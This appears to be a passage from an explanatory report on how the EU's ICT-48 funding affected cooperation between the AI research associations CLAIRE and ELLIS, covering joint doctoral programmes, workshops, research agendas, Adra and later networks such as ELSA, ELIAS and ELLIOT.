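At least four of VISION's nine partners (Leiden, Cork, Inria and CTU) also belonged to TAILOR, one of the networks VISION was supposed to coordinate. Only CTU, the university that CIIRC is part of, belonged to ELISE, the network that ELLIS had started.

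## Did the Commission's money divide CLAIRE and ELLIS or bring them together?

CLAIRE and ELLIS agreed to work together in 2018, two years before the ICT-48 projects started. The Commission's money led their projects to meet regularly and produce a few things jointly, but neither association changed its plan for a laboratory as a result. ELISE also did much to build up ELLIS as a separate organisation.

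### The 2018 agreement

In a note added to its open letter, ELLIS said the two groups had agreed to endorse each other's proposals, treat them as complementary and coordinate their efforts, while keeping "the unique characteristics of the two proposals". In its own account of the agreement, CLAIRE also described the joint push for computing "at Google scale" and said that many people now supported both initiatives.

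This agreement was easy to make because neither group had to give up any part of its plan, and nobody had yet offered to fund either one. Neither account covers what would happen if both groups applied for the same money, or if a government wanted to build only one laboratory. The Commission proposed a single "lighthouse centre" in February 2020, and within a week the two groups were disagreeing about it in the press.

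### Four grants and one coordinator

ICT-48 gave CLAIRE and ELLIS reasons both to compete and to cooperate. Only four of the 14 consortia could win a network grant, but the competition did little damage to relations between CLAIRE and ELLIS because TAILOR and ELISE both won. The main sign of rivalry came in March 2020, when each side announced the results as a victory for its own approach.

The coordination grant was more awkward, because it put Holger Hoos, the chair of CLAIRE, in charge of coordinating ELISE, a network that ELLIS had initiated. ELISE could not ignore him, because the Commission had instructed the networks, in its call text on CORDIS, to spread their knowledge "in cooperation with the coordination and support action". But Hoos had no control over ELISE's budget and little project money of his own. FBK, one of VISION's partners, had a share of €176,250 over four years, or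 about €44,000 a year, enough to pay someone to organise meetings.

### What the networks did together

All four networks and VISION founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), which opened on 3 November 2021. In *International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)*, Ioannis Pitas (2021) credits AI4Media and VISION with the initiative. Pitas works at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, which coordinates the academy. Soon after the launch, he counted 67 members, 50 of them universities. On CORDIS, AI4Media later reported 80 members, 243 students and 82 courses.

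ELISE helped to found AIDA but also paid for ELLIS's doctoral programme. ELISE's final report to the Commission gives a total of 434 PhD students and postdocs, chosen from over 8,000 applicants, against a target of 200. AIDA mostly pools courses and lecturers, while the ELLIS programme recruits researchers and finds them advisers at different institutions. Still, the Commission had hoped for one "unique and world-recognised brand" for European PhDs in AI, and by 2024 its networks were promoting at least two brands.

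ELISE was much slower to join the theme development workshops, where researchers met people from one industry and worked out what research it needed. CLAIRE held the first two in 2020 with the European Space Agency, on climate change and observing the Earth from space, according to its *Theme Development Workshops*. VISION then wrote a template so that the networks could run their own.

Organiser lists for four of the later workshops show who took part. *Report on the key findings from the Theme Development Workshop* (Balzert-Walter, Bomhof and colleagues, 2021) covers the workshop on the public sector, and a report with the same title (Kiefer, Hoppstädter and colleagues, 2022) covers the one on bias and disinformation. The other two lists come from invitations, Amsterdam Data Science's *AI for Future Energy and Sustainability (Theme Development Workshop)* and AI-on-Demand Platform's *Second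 cross-cutting Theme Development Workshop* (2023).

| Date | Subject | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 9 September 2021 | Public sector | CLAIRE, TAILOR, VISION |
| 18 May 2022 | Bias and disinformation | CLAIRE, AI4Media, HumanE-AI-Net, TAILOR, VISION |
| 23 February 2023 | Energy and sustainability | CLAIRE, HumanE-AI-Net, TAILOR, VISION |
| 13 September 2023 | Trusted AI | CLAIRE, ELLIS, VISION and six networks, including ELISE |

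ELISE stayed out of the first three workshops and joined the fourth, three years after the grants began. Its absence in May 2022 is the most significant, because that workshop was meant to involve all the networks and ELISE was the only one missing. It is unclear whether ELISE turned down an invitation or never got one. CLAIRE had described the series from the start as a joint plan with VISION, TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net. ELISE also had its own industry contacts, including more than 80 companies connected to the ELLIS PhD programme, and may have seen no need for a format that CLAIRE had designed.

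The joint research agenda is better evidence of cooperation. Each ICT-48 network had already published its own agenda, as the call required. The call did not ask for a common one, but the networks wrote it anyway, together with two newer networks, ELSA (AI safety and security) and euROBIN (robotics). VISION's final report names TAILOR and ELISE as leaders of this work, so the network that grew out of CLAIRE and the one that grew out of ELLIS had to agree on a text. The networks launched the agenda in Brussels on 4 July 2023, and AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023) announced the first version that September.

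An agenda like this is easier to agree on than a budget, because the writers can add topics until everyone is satisfied. The European Commission counts nine research challenges in the 2024 version, from speeding up science with AI to making large general-purpose models safe. But the agenda had some practical use, since Adra, the Commission's partner for AI funding, drew on it when updating the roadmap that guides EU research calls.

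VISION spent most of its last year on structures for cooperation. After a review at the end of its third year, it created a common visual identity for the networks, designed to preserve the "distinct identity" of each. The networks' coordinators met every quarter and their project managers every month, while the groups for AIDA and the joint agenda met only occasionally. VISION had also set out to build an online map of who does what in European AI research. When the project ended in August 2024, the map was still a "first prototype" and had not yet moved to the AI-on-demand platform. The Commission now describes the map as though it were finished. It may have improved since, but only after VISION's funding ran out.

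The Commission also credits the first networks with nearly 4,000 publications. It doesn't say how many had authors from more than one network, which would be the most direct measure of whether coordination changed anyone's research.

In June 2024, 200 people from ELISE and ELLIS attended ELISE's closing conference in Helsinki while VISION held its community workshop in Thessaloniki. FCAI's *Major European AI/ML conference organised by the ELISE project in Helsinki* reports that the Helsinki group joined the workshop by video for three sessions on continuing the networks' work after the grants. After nearly four years, the two communities were planning together, though they still held separate meetings.

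### Cooperation without a grant

The Commission had paid for much of this work. VISION existed to arrange it, and the networks had promised to take part. The actions CLAIRE and ELLIS took when no grant obliged them are better evidence of whether they wanted to cooperate.

CLAIRE and ELLIS campaigned together for research money. At a summit in July 2020, EU leaders cut €13.5 billion from the planned budget of Horizon Europe, more than 15% of the total, according to the European Research Council (ERC, 2020). In a joint open letter, probably written after that summit, CLAIRE, ELLIS and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) asked the European Parliament and national governments to adopt the programme quickly and with its full budget. They wrote it voluntarily, but a smaller programme would hurt all three, and they could oppose a cut without agreeing on how to spend the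 money.

Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, is a mixed case. Adra's *About Us* says that CLAIRE, ELLIS, EurAI and two industry-linked associations, one for big data and one for robotics, founded it on 21 May 2021. They set it up as the private side of a partnership with the Commission. According to Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021), the Commission would put in €1.3 billion by 2030 and private investors would match it.

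The public half of the partnership's funding alone was 26 times the ICT-48 budget. CLAIRE and ELLIS were free to stay out, but they would then have had less say over where that money went. CLAIRE's Morten Irgens became Adra's vice president for AI and research. The incentive to join did come from Commission money, but not from ICT-48. The timing also rules out the ICT-48 projects as the cause. The five associations published a joint agenda for the partnership in September 2020, the same month the projects started, so they must have been working on it before then.

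Even as partners in Adra, CLAIRE and ELLIS kept to their own messages. When Adra signed its agreement with the Commission, Irgens spoke for CLAIRE about helping "all of Europe and all Europeans". Arnold Smeulders, speaking for ELLIS, called machine learning "the most spectacular drive in research and innovation" in decades. Fredrik Heintz, who led TAILOR and belonged to CLAIRE's leadership team, represented EurAI.

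On 30 September 2021, CLAIRE and ELLIS shared the €100,000 innovation award of the German AI Prize, given by the newspaper WELT. Hoos and Nuria Oliver, who had argued for opposite plans in Times Higher Education 19 months earlier, collected it in Berlin. The jury had paired the organisations, so the prize isn't evidence that they chose to cooperate. In AIhub's *CLAIRE and ELLIS receive German AI Prize 2021* (2021), however, Hoos pointed out that many of his colleagues in ELLIS were also affiliated with CLAIRE. Philipp Slusallek, another of CLAIRE's founders, called for "more cooperation and joint projects between CLAIRE and ELLIS as organisations".

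The last two words suggest that, a year into the grants, Slusallek thought the associations themselves still did too little together, although their researchers had shared projects since before ICT-48. He was speaking for CLAIRE, and ELLIS did not make the same appeal in that announcement.

### How far could €12 million go?

ELISE's grant was €3 million a year, a tenth of the annual budget that ELLIS had wanted for a single institute. An equal split among the 23 full partners would have given each about €130,000 a year.

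To become an ELLIS unit, an institution had to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years. According to ELLIS's 2020 position paper, the first units had together committed more than €200 million of their own funding, about 17 times ELISE's grant.

Pledges like these can look bigger than they are, because a university may count salaries it would have paid anyway. It is fairer to compare the grant with the money for the network itself. Each unit had to spend at least €300,000 a year, a fifth of the minimum investment, on activities such as exchange visits and workshops. If a fifth of the €200 million went to such activities, that would be €40 million, still more than three times the grant.

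The grant of €3 million a year probably could not have made ELLIS give up an institute plan that its members were already funding themselves. It did help pay for the PhD programme and travel between sites, which no single university had much reason to fund. ELISE also helped ELLIS set up a permanent structure, with committees for membership, fundraising, research programmes and cooperation with other networks. The number of ELLIS units grew from 34 in 2022 to 41 by the end of the project. Some of that growth would surely have happened anyway, but ELISE claims a part in it. This support strengthened ELLIS as a separate organisation rather than merging it into something shared with CLAIRE.

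CLAIRE had even less reason to change its plans because of the grants. It was not a partner in VISION, and its 2020 announcement, published by DFKI, called the €50 million "seed funding" for "much larger investments in the near future". The prospect of those investments was more likely to influence CLAIRE than the grants themselves. The larger investments did not arrive, and three years into the grants, CLAIRE (2023) was still asking for "large-scale and effective investment" in public AI infrastructure.

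The ELLIS board's own statement followed four days later, and the networks launched their joint research agenda four days after that. In just over a week, the two associations had repeated different plans for where European AI researchers should work, although people from both had agreed on what those researchers should study.

### The later networks

The Commission now has nine networks of excellence, five of them newer than ICT-48. It made cooperation a more explicit condition for the newer ones. One of the later calls, listed on CORDIS as *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, requires applicants to set aside tasks for working with the other networks, including the ICT-48 projects, and with the partnership that Adra represents.

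ELLIS has benefited particularly from these later grants. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, started in September 2022 with 26 members, €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from the UK and Switzerland. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) describes a network that "builds on and extends ELLIS" and copies its structure of research programmes, local units and a PhD and postdoc scheme. CISPA, a German information security research centre that belongs to the ELLIS unit in Saarbrücken, coordinated ELSA.

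ELSA's ties to ELLIS grew closer over time. It took in fifteen more members, which represented eleven ELLIS units, according to the University of Freiburg, one of the fifteen. In an April 2026 presentation, ELSA (2026) also listed an "ELLIS Lighthouse Committee", which CISPA coordinates. The Commission gave the network an extra year, and its new end date is August 2026 (CISPA, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*).

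ELIAS, the European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability, began in September 2023 with about €11 million for four years. ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS* states that an institution can apply to join the project's virtual research centre only if it already belongs to an ELLIS unit. ELIAS also took over funding of the ELLIS PhD programme from ELISE. One of its aims, according to CORDIS's *European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability*, is to increase the number of ELLIS Fellows and Scholars who work on sustainability.

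The membership rule means that ELLIS, a private association, helps decide who can join a network that the EU pays for. The rule saves ELIAS from repeating ELLIS's reviews of its units, and it has not kept the network small or confined to rich countries. The fifteen institutions in the network's latest expansion include the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv. But a good laboratory outside the ELLIS units can't apply, however relevant its research is. That fits badly with the Commission's wish, in its later call, for networks that would help "all European AI teams" to reach the highest level.

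CLAIRE's ties to the newer networks are looser. DFKI, one of its founding members, coordinated dAIEDGE, a network for AI that runs on devices. CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI* lists €10.7 million for it from September 2023 to August 2026. CLAIRE had the same weak kind of tie to AI4Media, which one of its members also led. None of the later networks appears on CLAIRE's list of projects, though the page still uses the old name and may be out of date. The list does include CONVOLVE, an EU project on energy-efficient chips, in which CLAIRE mainly handles communication. ENFIELD, a network of 30 partners led by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has no obvious tie to either association.

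The largest of the new projects, ELLIOT, connects the two sides again. It has €25 million to develop open AI models that can handle text, images and other data, and runs from July 2025 to June 2029. ELLIS's *New EU Project ELLIOT Aims to Advance Multimodal Generalist Foundation Models* lists it among the projects that build on ELLIS. But ELLIS Alicante's *EU Horizon Europe Projects* names CERTH as its coordinator. CERTH had led AI4Media under Yiannis Kompatsiaris, a CLAIRE member.

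Together, ELISE, ELSA, ELIAS and ELLIOT account for about €55 million, more than the Commission spent on all of ICT-48. The money goes to the partner institutions, not to ELLIS itself, and many of those institutions may also belong to CAIRNE. But the researchers who receive it work in networks that use ELLIS's units and PhD programme, and ELIAS also uses ELLIS membership as an entry requirement. CLAIRE still has influence, though it is less visible. For example, in March 2026 ELIAS, ELLIOT and ENFIELD held a theme development workshop on trustworthy AI, using the format that CLAIRE had started with the European Space Agency six years earlier.
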